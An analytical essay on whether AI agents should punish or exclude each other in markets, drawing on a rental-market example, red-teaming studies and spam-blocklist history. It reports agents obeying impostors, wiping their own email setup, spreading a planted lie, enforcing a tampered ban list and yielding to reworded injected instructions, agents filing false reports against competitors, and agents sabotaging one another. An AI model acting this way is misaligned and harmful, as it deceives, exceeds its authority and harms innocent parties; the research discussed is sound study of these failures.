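The market is a poor test of deterrence because the trolls were fixed programs that would cheat however many points they lost, so the experiment measured the drawbacks of punishment but gave it little chance to work. Ren and colleagues' fraudsters also had a fixed order to deceive. None of these experiments included an owner who could see the losses and tell the agent to stop. The claim that a boycott makes fraud unprofitable, and so persuades firms to give it up, therefore still rests on theory and on evidence from human markets.

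## How often would the innocent be punished?

Even if peer exclusion deterred fraud, it would punish some honest firms. The share of excluded firms that are honest depends on how accurate the accusations are and how common fraud is. When fraud is rare, most of the firms accused by a fairly accurate detector can still be innocent.

Suppose 10,000 rental agents work in a market and 100 of them serve fraudsters. A detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It flags 90 guilty agents and 198 innocent ones, so if the network excludes every flagged agent, 69% of the excluded are innocent. This happens because innocent agents outnumber guilty ones 99 to 1, so even a low error rate flags many of them. If fraud were ten times as common, the same detector would flag 900 guilty agents and 180 innocent ones, and the innocent share would fall to 17%.

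A flagged agent in the first market still has a 31% chance of serving a fraudster. The tenant's agent should refuse to pay a deposit once that chance reaches 20%, so the flag justifies refusing, even though it is a poor reason to exclude a firm.

A second opinion helps a great deal if it is independent. Suppose two agents examine each firm, and the network excludes a firm's agent only if both flag the firm. The network then excludes 81 guilty agents and about 4 innocent ones, which cuts the innocent share of exclusions to about 5%. But 19 guilty agents escape instead of 10.

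If the two agents run on the same model and make the same errors, the second report adds no information, and 69% of the excluded agents are still innocent. If the second agent repeats only one in ten of the first one's false accusations, about 20 innocent agents are excluded, roughly a fifth of all exclusions. If it repeats half of them, more than half of the excluded agents are innocent.

The number of agents that examine each firm also matters. When ten agents examine every firm and one flag is enough to exclude it, an honest firm has an 18% chance of exclusion (1 − 0.98¹⁰) if the agents err independently. The network would shut out about 1,800 honest firms along with the 100 fraudulent ones. Requiring two flags would still exclude about 160 honest firms, and requiring three would exclude about 9. Two reports against a firm on a blocklist therefore mean little unless the list also shows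 how many agents found nothing wrong, which agents have little reason to report.

### Two agents, one mistake

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe two agents that made the same error and treated their agreement as confirmation. In February 2026, the team set up agents on OpenClaw, the software behind the attack on Scott Shambaugh, and gave them email accounts and access to the chat platform Discord. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

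One researcher emailed two of the agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over his Discord and email accounts. Both agents correctly disbelieved the email, but they checked it by asking on Discord. The owner's account replied that he was still their creator, and they accepted this as proof, although an impostor in control of the account would have said the same. One agent described the other's agreement as "good redundancy". If the warning had been true, both would have gone on obeying the impostor.

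Doug and Mira ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, but that may not be why they made the same mistake. They also had the same owner and the same way of recognizing him. Agents built on different models could share an error too, for example if they all looked up a landlord in the same out-of-date property register. Anyone who counts reports needs to know which model produced each one and what evidence it rests on. Shapira and colleagues looked for failures without trying to measure how common they are, so the case doesn't show how often agents' errors coincide.

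### A daily fee reported as a crime

Agents can also punish the innocent for no good reason, as some of Teo's models did when they fined the most generous players. The agent that tried to report a daily fee to the FBI did so because it had misunderstood its own business.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether language models could run a vending machine over many simulated weeks. Each agent began with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2 to operate the machine. It had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the takings. A run ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

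In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so its attempts to restock the machine failed. It also got the rule wrong, treating ten days without sales as the end of the business. It looked for a support team that did not exist and emailed executives about a "critical system failure". Eventually it declared the business closed, and when the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it tried to contact the FBI.

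The charge was real, and a recipient who checked only the account would have confirmed it. But the agent wrongly believed that it had closed the business and no longer owed the money. Recipients therefore need to check a report's interpretation as well as its facts, which takes longer. In the rental market, for example, a tenant's agent might correctly report that a landlord kept a deposit after the tenant withdrew, without noticing that the contract allowed it.

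Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the most successful model in the test, averaging $2,218 across five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. An agent's commercial record may therefore be a poor guide to whether to believe its accusations. But the error comes from a single run of an old model, and current models may be less prone to such errors. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, has since extended it to a simulated year and to several competing agents, according to *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind.

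### False reports against competitors

The calculations above assume that reporters try to be accurate. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied markets in which half of the agents had no such concern. They built three simulations, each with rules adapted from real policies:

- In social media marketing, each agent advertises a product and 64 simulated users vote for their favorite posts. The rules come from Meta's advertising policies and forbid deceptive claims.
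- In the chatbot market, two agents answer the same request and five simulated users choose the better answer. The rules come from OpenAI's policies.
- In fishing, agents catch fish from a shared lake whose stock grows back. If they take too many, the stock collapses and nobody earns any more. The rules come from a United Nations code on responsible fisheries.

Every agent knew the rules and could report others in any of the 15 rounds. The instructions warned that a report might get its target banned.

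Ye and Steinhardt created the bad agents in two ways. They fine-tuned some (trained an existing model further) on bad advice and insecure code, which earlier research had found can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks. They gave each of the others one of three prompts. The mildest told the agent to win by any means, the second hinted that it could get competitors removed, and the third told it to invent reasons for reporting them. Each simulation used only one kind of bad agent.

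At first, any report removed its target for the rest of the run. In marketing and the chatbot market, the fine-tuned bad agents' reports were false much more often than the good agents' reports, although the bad agents' fine-tuning had nothing to do with reporting. Some wrote down their motive, including a marketing agent that reported a competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few threatened rivals or asked other agents to report a third agent. The rule did little to protect anyone, because good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones in both markets.

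In fishing, by contrast, most of the fine-tuned agents' reports were accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to incentives. A marketing agent gains from the removal of any competitor, honest or not, while a fisher has a particular reason to remove those who overfish. The prompted agents did not make this distinction. Even those told only to win at any cost filed so many false reports in fishing that most agents were gone within three rounds.

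The pattern seems to hold for more than one model. The main experiments used a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, and agents built on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B behaved similarly. When Ye and Steinhardt doubled the fine-tuning data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples, bad agents filed more false reports and good agents filed more accurate ones. The number of competitors made no clear difference.

The chatbot result is somewhat less striking than it looks because the instructions encouraged agents to connect reporting with competition. Every agent, good or bad, had instructions to consider how to improve its place on the leaderboard and whether its last opponent had done something worth reporting. The marketing agents received no such reminder.

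Some of the reports counted as false were probably true. A language model classified which agents had broken the rules, and a check with a stronger model showed that it had missed between a fifth and a quarter of the offenders. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference between good and bad agents, since the same model judged the reports of both.

The rental market has both kinds of incentive. A landlord's agent gains when any competing landlord disappears, much as in the marketing simulation. A tenant's agent gains mostly when frauds are removed, unless its owner wants a flat that another tenant is about to take. A platform could therefore give less weight to reports from the accused's direct competitors. Ye and Steinhardt suggest this for future work but did not test it.

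### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt then compared five mechanisms for deciding what should happen after a report.

1. Naive removes every reported agent.
2. Checked adds a test before removal. A small language model reads the target's last three rounds of actions, the rules and the reporter's reason. The target goes only if the model finds a clear violation. A false report costs the sender nothing, so it can try again in the next round.
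3. Backfire uses the same test, but removes the reporter if the report fails.
4. RepVote keeps a reliability score for each reporter and uses it to decide when to run the test.
5. EscRepVote does the same, but lowers the score more sharply with each further false report.

In RepVote, an agent that has made v valid reports and f false ones has a reliability of

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + f).

The constants α and β set an agent's starting reliability score, which is 2/3 when α = 2 and β = 1. Each report adds the reporter's reliability to the target's suspicion score, and the test runs once that score reaches 2/3. A newcomer can therefore trigger a test alone, but an agent with a worse record needs others to report the same target. After the test, the suspicion score returns to zero and the outcome goes on the record of every agent that contributed.

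EscRepVote changes the last term:

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)).

Under EscRepVote with k = 3, the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9. A reporter with one valid report and three false ones therefore has a reliability of 3/(3 + 1 + 18), or 0.14, compared with 3/(3 + 1 + 3), or 0.43, under RepVote. Two such reporters could trigger a test under RepVote, but it would take five under EscRepVote.

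The steeper penalty is meant to stop agents from using true reports to build up credit for false ones. By Ye and Steinhardt's formulas, an agent that files 300 reports can include 100 false ones under RepVote, but only 9 under EscRepVote, and still end with at least its starting reliability.

The same formula eventually gives honest reporters low scores. A careful agent that is wrong 2% of the time would make 200 errors in 10,000 reports, and its reliability would fall to 0.14, the same score as the agent with three false reports out of four. The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, too short for this to matter, but a rental platform would need to let old mistakes expire. It would also need to stop a dishonest agent from returning under a new identity, because every newcomer starts at 2/3.

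### What the comparison found

Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism on how well it separated rule-breakers from rule-abiding agents. They plotted the share of rule-breakers removed against the share of rule-abiding agents removed, round by round. The score is the area under this curve divided by the area that random removal would give. A score of 1 is no better than chance, and a score of 2 means, roughly, that rule-breakers were twice as likely to be removed.

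Three markets and four kinds of bad agent give 12 settings. The table shows the scores with fine-tuned bad agents, and then each mechanism's range across all 12 settings.

| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Range over 12 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74–3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92–5.07 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72–6.83 |
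| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25–7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77–4.47 |

Checking reports before acting on them clearly improved results. Checked scored at least as high as Naive in every setting, even though its test used a very small model. Checked sometimes took more resources to run than the reputation systems because every report led to a test.

Backfire had both impressive results and the worst one. In the chatbot market, it scored 6.83 when the bad agents were told to file false reports, because they lied so often that they got themselves removed. With fine-tuned bad agents in the same market, it scored 0.72, worse than removing agents at random. Good agents sometimes file mistaken reports, and the test sometimes rejects true ones. Under Backfire, either error removes the reporter. Using heavy penalties to deter false complaints is therefore risky, because they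 also fall on honest witnesses.

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and missed second place by 0.01 in the other. It never removes an agent for a false report, but gives that agent's later reports less weight. Ye and Steinhardt conclude that it is the safest choice for a designer who does not know what kind of bad agents to expect. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since a separate set of four runs gave EscRepVote a score of 3.40 in the marketing setting, compared with 2.76 in the eight main runs.

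None of these scores would be good enough for a market in which fraud is rare. The detector in the rental example is 45 times as likely to flag a guilty agent as an innocent one, yet 69% of the agents it flags are innocent. If a mechanism were only 2.76 times as likely to remove a guilty agent as an innocent one, and 1% of agents were guilty, about 97% of the agents it removed would be innocent. This extrapolation is rough because half of the agents in the simulations were bad. A market with fewer bad agents would also have fewer false reporters, so the mechanism might do better there, but a platform could not assume that it would.

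Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that their simulations are simplified and divide agents too neatly into good and bad. They varied how a mechanism weighs reports, but the reports were always voluntary and the penalty was always removal. They suggest that temporary suspension or reduced visibility might harm the innocent less but would also be a weaker deterrent. They did not test an adversary that tries to fool the model that checks the reports.

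Identifying offenders is harder in the rental market than in the simulations because a model can't tell a copied listing from the original without the platform's records. In contrast, it can often recognize a deceptive claim or an insult from the post alone.

That favors the middle position, and so does the way these mechanisms work. In all but Naive, peers only supply reports, and a central system tests those reports before it removes anyone. Naive is the closest of the five to a blocklist that agents obey automatically, and it was usually the worst at telling the guilty from the innocent.

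### When one agent believes another

Outside these simulations, accusations often pass from one agent to the next with no central system to stop them, and each recipient decides how much to trust the sender. Shapira and colleagues recorded several cases of this.

In one of them, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a made-up password secret, then asked it to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it wiped its local email setup instead. This cut off its access to email, and its owner had to reinstall the software. Ash later described the incident on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

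The next day, acquaintances told the researchers that an agent from outside the study had put Ash on an "arrests" list. The agent accused Ash of deleting the password without authorization, "which constitutes credential theft". Ash had behaved recklessly, but this charge was false. The person whose password it was had asked for the deletion, and the email was still on the server. The accuser apparently drew a legal conclusion without checking these facts. Nothing suggests that other agents acted on the list, which has since disappeared. Ash's owner and the researchers heard about it only by luck, and otherwise could not have contested the charge.

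A deliberate lie spread further when, after the main two weeks, a researcher posing as Ash's owner told it that a man called "Haman Harasha" was threatening the owner and all Jews. She told Ash to warn everybody it could. Ash emailed its whole contact list and others, contacting at least 52 agents according to the project's logs. A temporary suspension unrelated to the experiment kept it from posting the claim on Moltbook. Several people who received the message asked the researcher about it within minutes, so they checked the claim more than Ash had.

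If each recipient had passed the accusation to a platform as its own report, the platform would have received dozens of reports based on one lie. Anyone who passes on a warning should therefore state who saw the original evidence and what it was, so that others can count it only once. Under RepVote or EscRepVote, the extra reports could trigger a test but could not by themselves remove the target. A blocklist that excludes anyone with ten reports would exclude the target on those reports alone.

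Ash also enforced a blocklist that someone had tampered with. A researcher persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for a Discord server, and Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit it, and later added a table of banned members with reasons such as violence or breaches of privacy. When he asked Ash to enforce the bans, it removed members from the server, including other researchers. Ash had also sent the link to another agent without being asked. The same method would work on a list of banned landlords, although Ash removed people rather than agents.

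Ash refused about half of the requests to act on the instructions planted in the document, though it always gave in once the researcher reworded them. In another test, a researcher tried to get an agent to broadcast a fake system update with hidden instructions for other agents. The agent decoded the message, recognized it as an attempt to steal data and refused to send it. The researcher also tried more than 14 combinations of fake system tags and role-play to get restricted technical content, and the agent refused them all. The agents seem to have been better at spotting an obvious attack than at doubting a plausible accusation from someone they took for their owner.

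Warnings between agents can also be right. A researcher asked Doug and Mira separately to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. When the two agents discussed the requests on Discord, Doug correctly warned Mira that the researcher was probing their systems. Mira asked their owner for guidance, but also accepted Doug's view and announced that it would refuse such requests from the researcher in future. Its only new evidence was Doug's account of the same conversation. Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira may not have followed it the next time the researcher asked.

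## Whose rules would agents enforce?

Agents can also get every fact right and still enforce a bad rule. If a landlord's agent asks $200 a month less than its neighbors, they may sanction it for undercutting them until it raises the rent. A perfect detector would have flagged the same agent, and the sanction worked, but neither fact shows that the rule is worth having.

### How a pointless rule survives

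Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how culture evolves, made this point with a model in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). The philosopher Chandra Sripada explains the model in *Punishment and the strategic structure of moral systems* (2005). The members of a large group meet repeatedly. In each round, they choose whether to cooperate and then whether to punish any of the others. Punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by k and the target's by h.

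It is hard to explain why anyone would accept k, the loss from punishing others. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishment is a public good, so members who cooperate but don't punish can exploit those who do. In Boyd and Richerson's model, members solve this by also punishing anyone who fails to punish. Once that strategy is common, no rare alternative does better, however large the group.

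Peer sanctions can sustain useless rules too. Suppose ten rental agents have a custom of waiting a day before they accept an offer. Each agent loses 5 points a round because of the delay, which helps nobody. Any agent can give up 1 point to take 3 from another.

1. An agent that accepts an offer at once saves 5 points. The other nine each take 3 from it, so it loses 27 and ends up 22 points worse off.
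2. Punishing costs 1 point. If agents could skip it freely, each would save the point, nobody would punish, and the custom would collapse.
3. Now suppose that skipping is also an offense. One agent accepts early and a second lets it pass. The other eight each take 3 from the second agent, which loses 24 points to save 1. They do so because they would face the same penalty if they held back.
4. Once all ten expect this, they all wait, and nobody has to pay for any punishment. The group loses 50 points a round to a custom that no member can profitably abandon alone.

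With n agents, and a gain of c from breaking the rule, the custom holds if

(n − 1)h > c and (n − 2)h > k.

Neither condition includes the rule's effect on everyone else. With the same numbers, peer sanctions would stop ten agents from stealing deposits if each theft earned the thief 5 points.

Sripada extends the model to any social rule by replacing "cooperate" with "comply". He argues that a severe enough punishment outweighs any selfish reason to break the rule. He counts ostracism and reputational damage as such punishments, so the result covers boycotts and blocklists as well as fines. The medieval merchants in Milgrom and colleagues' harsher model relied on the same mechanism when they boycotted anyone who did not join a boycott.

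He contrasts punishment with reciprocity, in which people answer like with like and which can support fewer rules. For instance, a man cannot stop his neighbor from beating a child by beating his own. When a tenant's agent declines to pay a firm that will not provide a flat, it is acting in a way close to reciprocity, and its refusal affects only firms that offer a bad deal. Someone who keeps a blocklist can use it to punish a firm for anything they dislike.

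Members of Boyd and Richerson's group cannot leave. Fowler (2005), in *Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation*, adds loners, who stay out of the group and live on a fixed income, like a hunter who goes alone instead of joining a party. In one of his examples, each member contributes 1, which adds 3 to the common good, so members of a fully cooperative group earn 2 each. Punishers can take over only if loners earn less than 2. Fowler concludes that punishment can support only rules that make a group more rewarding than staying out, which contradicts the "anything else" in Boyd and Richerson's title.

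Agents' ability to leave limits how bad a rule can be, but the limit may be loose. If each of the ten rental agents would earn 20 points a round in the market without the custom, 15 with it, and 8 elsewhere, they stay. The custom would have to reduce an agent's income by more than 12 points a round to drive it away. Being able to leave also does little to help the target of a boycott, since losing the market is the penalty.

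### People who punish the generous

In laboratory games, some people punish behavior that benefits everyone. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) describes a public goods game run in 16 places around the world. As in Fehr and Gächter's similar game, players could pay to fine each other.

Players in some places punished almost only low contributors, but in others they punished high contributors just as much, and in several the option to punish no longer improved cooperation. Herrmann and colleagues found more of this antisocial punishment in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation, meaning people were more accepting of things like tax evasion and fare dodging.

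Revenge probably explains part of why low contributors punished generous players, because those who had lost money could guess who had fined them. A generous player can also make the others look bad. Players everywhere had the same powers to punish, and the results depended on what they chose to punish.

That is awkward for supporters of peer enforcement, who want it most where courts and regulators are weak. If the pattern carries over to agents, peer enforcement may go wrong most often in those same places. It might not carry over, since the study shows a correlation among people, and agents' habits come from their training and instructions. Even so, some of Teo's models fined the most generous players, though apparently not out of revenge.

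### The harmless berry

Learning agents will also enforce a pointless rule if they are rewarded for it. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained groups of eight agents to gather berries worth 4 points each in a simple two-dimensional world. One kind of berry was poisonous, and 100 time steps after eating it, an agent began to earn only 1 point per berry. The delay made it hard for agents to learn which kind was poisonous.

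Agents could also fire a beam that cost the shooter 20 points and the target 35. Köster and colleagues compared three sets of rules:

- With no taboo, punishing anyone was always a loss.
- With one taboo, an agent that ate a poisonous berry changed color in the eyes of the others, and whoever hit it with the beam gained 15 points instead of losing 20.
- With two taboos, eating one kind of harmless berry had the same consequences.

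The taboo on poison made the group better off because it replaced a vague, delayed harm with an immediate one, so agents learned what to avoid. Adding the pointless taboo increased the group's total reward further, even though each punishment still lowered that total by 20 points, since the target lost 35 and the punisher gained 15.

Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice. Agents use the same skill to spot and punish a marked agent whichever berry it ate, so the extra taboo gave them more chances to learn enforcement. They had to learn to avoid each taboo berry separately, and did so faster once others enforced the rules reliably. An earlier version of the work, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), reports the benefit in the middle stages of learning, which suggests that the extra taboo sped up learning more than it produced a lasting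 gain.

A supporter of peer enforcement can take this as a defense of communities that enforce trivial customs. Their agents might act faster when a real fraud appears, and that benefit might outweigh the burden of the customs. On this reading, nobody should rush to abolish a harmless convention among rental agents.

The agents may simply have learned to punish whoever was marked. They earned 15 points for punishing either offense, so they had no reason to care whether the berry was poisonous. The group benefited because the researchers had made one of the two taboos useful. If the researchers had banned only the harmless berry, the agents could have learned to enforce that rule too, without preventing any poisoning.

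The second reading seems more relevant to the rental market. An agent lost little by giving up the harmless berry because there were plenty of others, whereas a landlord who follows a pointless custom, such as waiting a day before accepting an offer, could lose a tenant. Developers can also let agents practice in simulations instead of on real firms. But the experiment does not show that agents invent pointless rules, since the researchers chose both taboos and rewarded the agents for enforcing them.

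### Conventions that nobody designed

Language-model agents can develop conventions by themselves, at least on simple matters. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 to 200 agents play a naming game. In each round, the researchers paired agents at random, and each agent picked a name from a list. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they did not. Agents remembered only their own recent rounds, and the researchers did not tell them that they belonged to a larger group.

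The groups still settled on shared names. They also came to favor some names over others, even when agents tested alone had shown no preference. An inspector who tested each agent separately could therefore miss a bias that appears only when the agents interact.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the same alternative name. Once this committed minority was large enough, the rest of the group switched to that name. The size needed varied widely with the model and the existing convention.

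A name harms nobody, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether agents would adopt a harmful convention. The agents also lost points automatically when they failed to match, and could not punish anyone. A small minority could have more influence if it could punish others. Among the ten rental agents in the example, two that always enforced the waiting custom would take 6 points from any agent that broke it, more than the 5 that agent would save by breaking it. A landlord with several agents in the market could use such punishment to try to establish a custom that suited him.

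### How much of Moltbook did people write?

Moltbook, the social network where Ash described wiping its email, might show what conventions agents follow outside the laboratory. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) searched 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments for posts that might prompt other agents to act and replies that warned against doing so.

Manik and Wang classified posts and replies by matching keywords. A post counted as "action-inducing" if it contained words such as "run", "use" or "should", and 18.4% of posts did. A reply counted as norm enforcement if it contained phrases such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this". These replies made up a larger share of the comments on action-inducing posts than on other posts, and insults were rare in both groups. Manik and Wang take this as a sign that agents regulate one another without human oversight.

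The evidence is thin. The study counts "you should read this poem" as an instruction, and a reply that calls an investment "risky" might be small talk. Agents endorsed posts more often than they warned about them, and most comments did neither. The data had about seven posts for every comment, so at least 85% of posts had no comment. A disapproving reply is a very mild sanction, and the study could not show whether any agent changed its behavior because of one.

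It is also unclear whose disapproval this was. Manik and Wang state that agents wrote all of the content, but did not test this. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), people got around Moltbook's checks to run high-volume spam campaigns and plant hidden instructions for agents. People therefore drove some of the activity on the site, but this does not show how much of the content in Manik and Wang's data they wrote.

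Even posts that agents wrote may follow human instructions closely. *When Agents Talk* describes configuration files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and compares the result to a programmable persona. Some owners give their agents more freedom than others. Under one set of rules in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), an agent must treat all interactions with other agents with caution and ignore instructions in their posts. A thousand agents with rules like these would appear to share a norm of caution, although their owners had written it.

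For the rental market, whose rules agents enforce matters more than whether agents can be said to have norms of their own. An owner may tell his agent to be cautious, and the agent may then warn others. But neither the owner nor his agent has authority over other people's agents. A rule remains a private convention unless a law or platform adopts it, even if it is copied into a thousand configuration files.

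### When the offense is a different instruction

In one Anthropic experiment, agents turned on each other although no norm prohibited what the others were doing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes Claude agents that shared a codebase but had different instructions about which programming language to convert it to. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the agents tried to stop and shut down one another, and often escalated to extreme measures, including sabotage.

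Each agent got in the others' way by following its instructions, and none was serving a bad owner. Calling this punishment would be a stretch, since nothing in the account suggests that the agents thought they were enforcing a rule. But an agent that treats opposition to its task as misconduct will see offenders everywhere in a market, where a landlord's agent is there partly to resist what a tenant's agent is trying to get.

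The experiment probably made conflict more likely than a market would, because its agents worked in the same software and could not all succeed. In a market, a tenant's agent that dislikes an offer can try another landlord. But it still needs to tell a counterpart that is doing wrong from one that is just doing its job for someone else, and three cases show how easily it could confuse them.

**The hard bargainer.** A firm with a real flat to let asks $2,500 a month and gives applicants an hour to decide. Its agent doesn't reveal that the firm would accept $2,300. The agent is meeting its duties of loyalty and confidentiality, as a tenant's agent does when it hides the tenant's maximum rent. Other agents may reasonably tell each other that the firm never lowers its price, which is true and useful. But if they refuse to deal with the firm for that reason, they punish its agent for being loyal,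 and owners would have to choose between an agent that gives way and one that nobody will deal with. A complaint would be fair if the agent had invented a rival applicant, because that breaks its duty of candor.

**The discounter.** The agents of 40 landlords have gradually come to ask $2,500 a month for similar flats. A 41st landlord's agent asks $2,300. The other agents stop referring tenants to it and report its price as bait for a scam. The report might look responsible, because a low price can be a sign of fraud. But the higher price brings each of the 40 landlords an extra $200 a month, or $8,000 in total, which their tenants pay.

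This custom would pass Fowler's test, because the landlords who follow it earn more than they would outside the market. His model includes only what participants and loners receive, so it leaves out tenants. The discounter has broken no rule that deserves protection. Its accusers may be committing an offense, because an agreement among competitors to shut out a discounter could break competition law in many countries.

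A landlord tells his agent not to disclose what the last tenant paid. The law where he operates doesn't require him to, and the last tenant might not want him to. Tenants' agents have come to expect the figure because it helps them bargain. A single agent may sensibly take the landlord's silence as a hint that the rent has jumped, and offer less or go elsewhere. But if all the agents agree to avoid him until he discloses the rent, they have in effect imposed a disclosure law on him.

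Some people would welcome that law. Unlike the discounter's accusers, the tenants' agents are trying to help the weaker side, and a legislature could reasonably require disclosure. It could also decide not to, for example to protect former tenants' privacy. The agents would be settling that political question without giving the landlord or the last tenant a say.

### A test for conventions

Supporters of peer enforcement can fairly reply that a ban on enforcing private conventions would leave people unprotected wherever laws are missing or slow to arrive. Mail operators blocked spam before many countries had laws against it. AI agents acting for tenants might adopt a custom of refusing to pay a deposit until the landlord proves he owns the flat. Even if no statute requires such proof, the custom would stop most scams based on copied listings and take an honest landlord a few minutes.

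Some conventions also protect people who cannot explain them. Köster and colleagues give the example of maize, which can cause long-term harm to people who depend on it unless they first soak it in an alkaline solution. Many cultures do this without knowing why it helps. Agents might likewise learn from many failed deals to avoid a certain kind of payment without being able to say what is wrong with it.

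This is a good reason to look into an odd custom before abolishing it, but a poor reason to punish people who depart from it. Generations of use have tested traditional ways of preparing food, whereas a convention among agents might be a week old and, as in Ashery and colleagues' experiment, might have spread because a stubborn minority held to it.

Boyd and Richerson's mechanism supports both protective and harmful conventions, so popularity and effective enforcement cannot distinguish them. Better criteria are whom a rule burdens and how breaking it affects other people. A landlord who will not prove ownership exposes tenants to theft, while one who undercuts his neighbors saves tenants money and hurts only competitors who want to charge more. These criteria settle the proof-of-ownership and price customs, but not disclosure, where each side has a reasonable interest.

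Disclosure needs a decision from somebody with authority over both sides, such as a legislature or a platform whose terms both owners have accepted. Peers could still enforce that decision. Köster and colleagues describe medieval Iceland, where an official called the law speaker could publicly label acts as unlawful and citizen juries declared offenders outlaws. There were no public enforcers, so citizens had to shun the outlaws themselves. They were also free to take an outlaw's property or kill him, which shows that a public decision about the rule does not by itself limit the penalty.

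A platform would not always choose well either. It might require landlords to disclose what the last tenant paid because tenants want to know, or forbid disclosure because landlords pay its fees. But a landlord could read the terms before joining, and a legislature could overrule them. Until a platform or legislature adopts a rule, each tenant's agent can ask for the last tenant's rent and lower its offer if the landlord won't say.

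## Can exclusion by peers be held to account?

Agents that enforce a properly adopted rule will still sometimes shut out the wrong firm, and that firm needs someone who can correct the mistake. Email has had this problem since the late 1990s. To keep out spam, network operators refuse mail from servers on shared blocklists, which private groups compile. Tenants' agents might act on a shared list of landlords in much the same way.

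### Lessig and Post on the blackhole list

The engineer Paul Vixie started the best-known early blocklist by blocking a persistent spammer on his own systems. Other operators then did the same, according to a student's notes from a Harvard class where he spoke (Berkman Center, *Barbed Wire on the Electronic Frontier*, 1999). The Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS), a California nonprofit he led, ran the list as the Realtime Blackhole List.

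In *Of Black Holes and Decentralized Law Making in Cyberspace* (2000), the law professor David Post describes the MAPS list as "a kind of group boycott". MAPS listed addresses that had sent spam, as well as networks that provided services to spammers or let outsiders hide the origin of their mail by sending it through the networks' servers. Subscribing networks could delete all mail to and from a listed address. A network that had never sent spam could therefore lose mail contact with subscribers because it had failed to stop others from sending it.

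Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, attacked the list in *The Spam Wars* (1998), a column for The Industry Standard. He called its supporters "vigilantes" and objected that private individuals were settling basic questions about how the internet should work. He wanted people to make these decisions together, in a setting where they could dissent without punishment, but he admitted that no such setting existed online.

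Post replied in *What Larry Doesn't Get* (2000) that one could just as easily call the vigilantes activists. He agreed with Lessig that the design of a network favors some values over others, but not that society must therefore choose the design collectively. He compared network design to English, which also shapes how people live even though nobody plans it. People decide for themselves which words to use, and Post thought a ministry in charge of English would do worse.

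The comparison makes the blocklist look better than it is, because a blocked sender can't make its mail arrive, while someone who dislikes a new word can keep using the old one. Post's better argument was that MAPS had only the power its subscribers gave it. A former employee explains in Spam Resource's *ramblings about maps and rbl* (2001) that MAPS could block mail only for operators who had set up their servers to use the list. An operator who thought the list unfair could drop it, and Post told the Harvard class that this was a form of accountability.

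MIT's network manager objected that operators subscribe to a blocklist and then impose it on their customers. Households in Cambridge that wanted broadband had only one provider. Post thought customers generally had enough choice, but said he would worry more if there were only one blocklist, or if Microsoft built one into its software. Vixie expected the blocklists to consolidate.

Blocklists among AI agents may be harder to defend by Post's own test. If most tenants' agents run on models from a few developers, and one developer trains its model to trust a particular blocklist of landlords, many tenants will subscribe to that list without choosing it.

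### Getting off a list

MIT itself had trouble with a second list, ORBS, which automatically searched for insecure mail servers and listed them without notice. The manager could not secure every computer on campus, and MIT ended up on a special list that took more begging to leave. MIT's fame helped in ways an obscure firm could not have counted on. Some companies made an exception for MIT while still blocking everyone else, and some operators stopped using ORBS when they found MIT on it.

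MAPS listed MIT too. The manager said the MAPS test relied on only a couple of messages and produced false positives, and he and Vixie disagreed about how much notice MIT had received. MAPS eventually removed MIT from the list. Vixie argued that it could do so because people ran his list, whereas a program ran ORBS.

MAPS had a good rule for correcting mistakes, which let any board member remove an entry even if another objected. In 1999, MAPS added about 80 spammers to the list each week and removed about half as many. Some of those removed had presumably stopped spamming, so the removals do not measure how often MAPS was wrong. Anyone could look up whether an address was on the list and why, but had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to see the whole list. Vixie conceded that the project sounded bad when looked at objectively. Most of the law students in the room thought private boycott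 lists were not accountable enough.

Other blocklists gave senders less recourse. In *Code Breaking* (2002), a column for CIO Insight, Lessig described SPEWS, which allowed no appeals. Its website answered the question of how to contact SPEWS with "One does not." An innocent sender's chance of clearing its name therefore depended on who ran the list.

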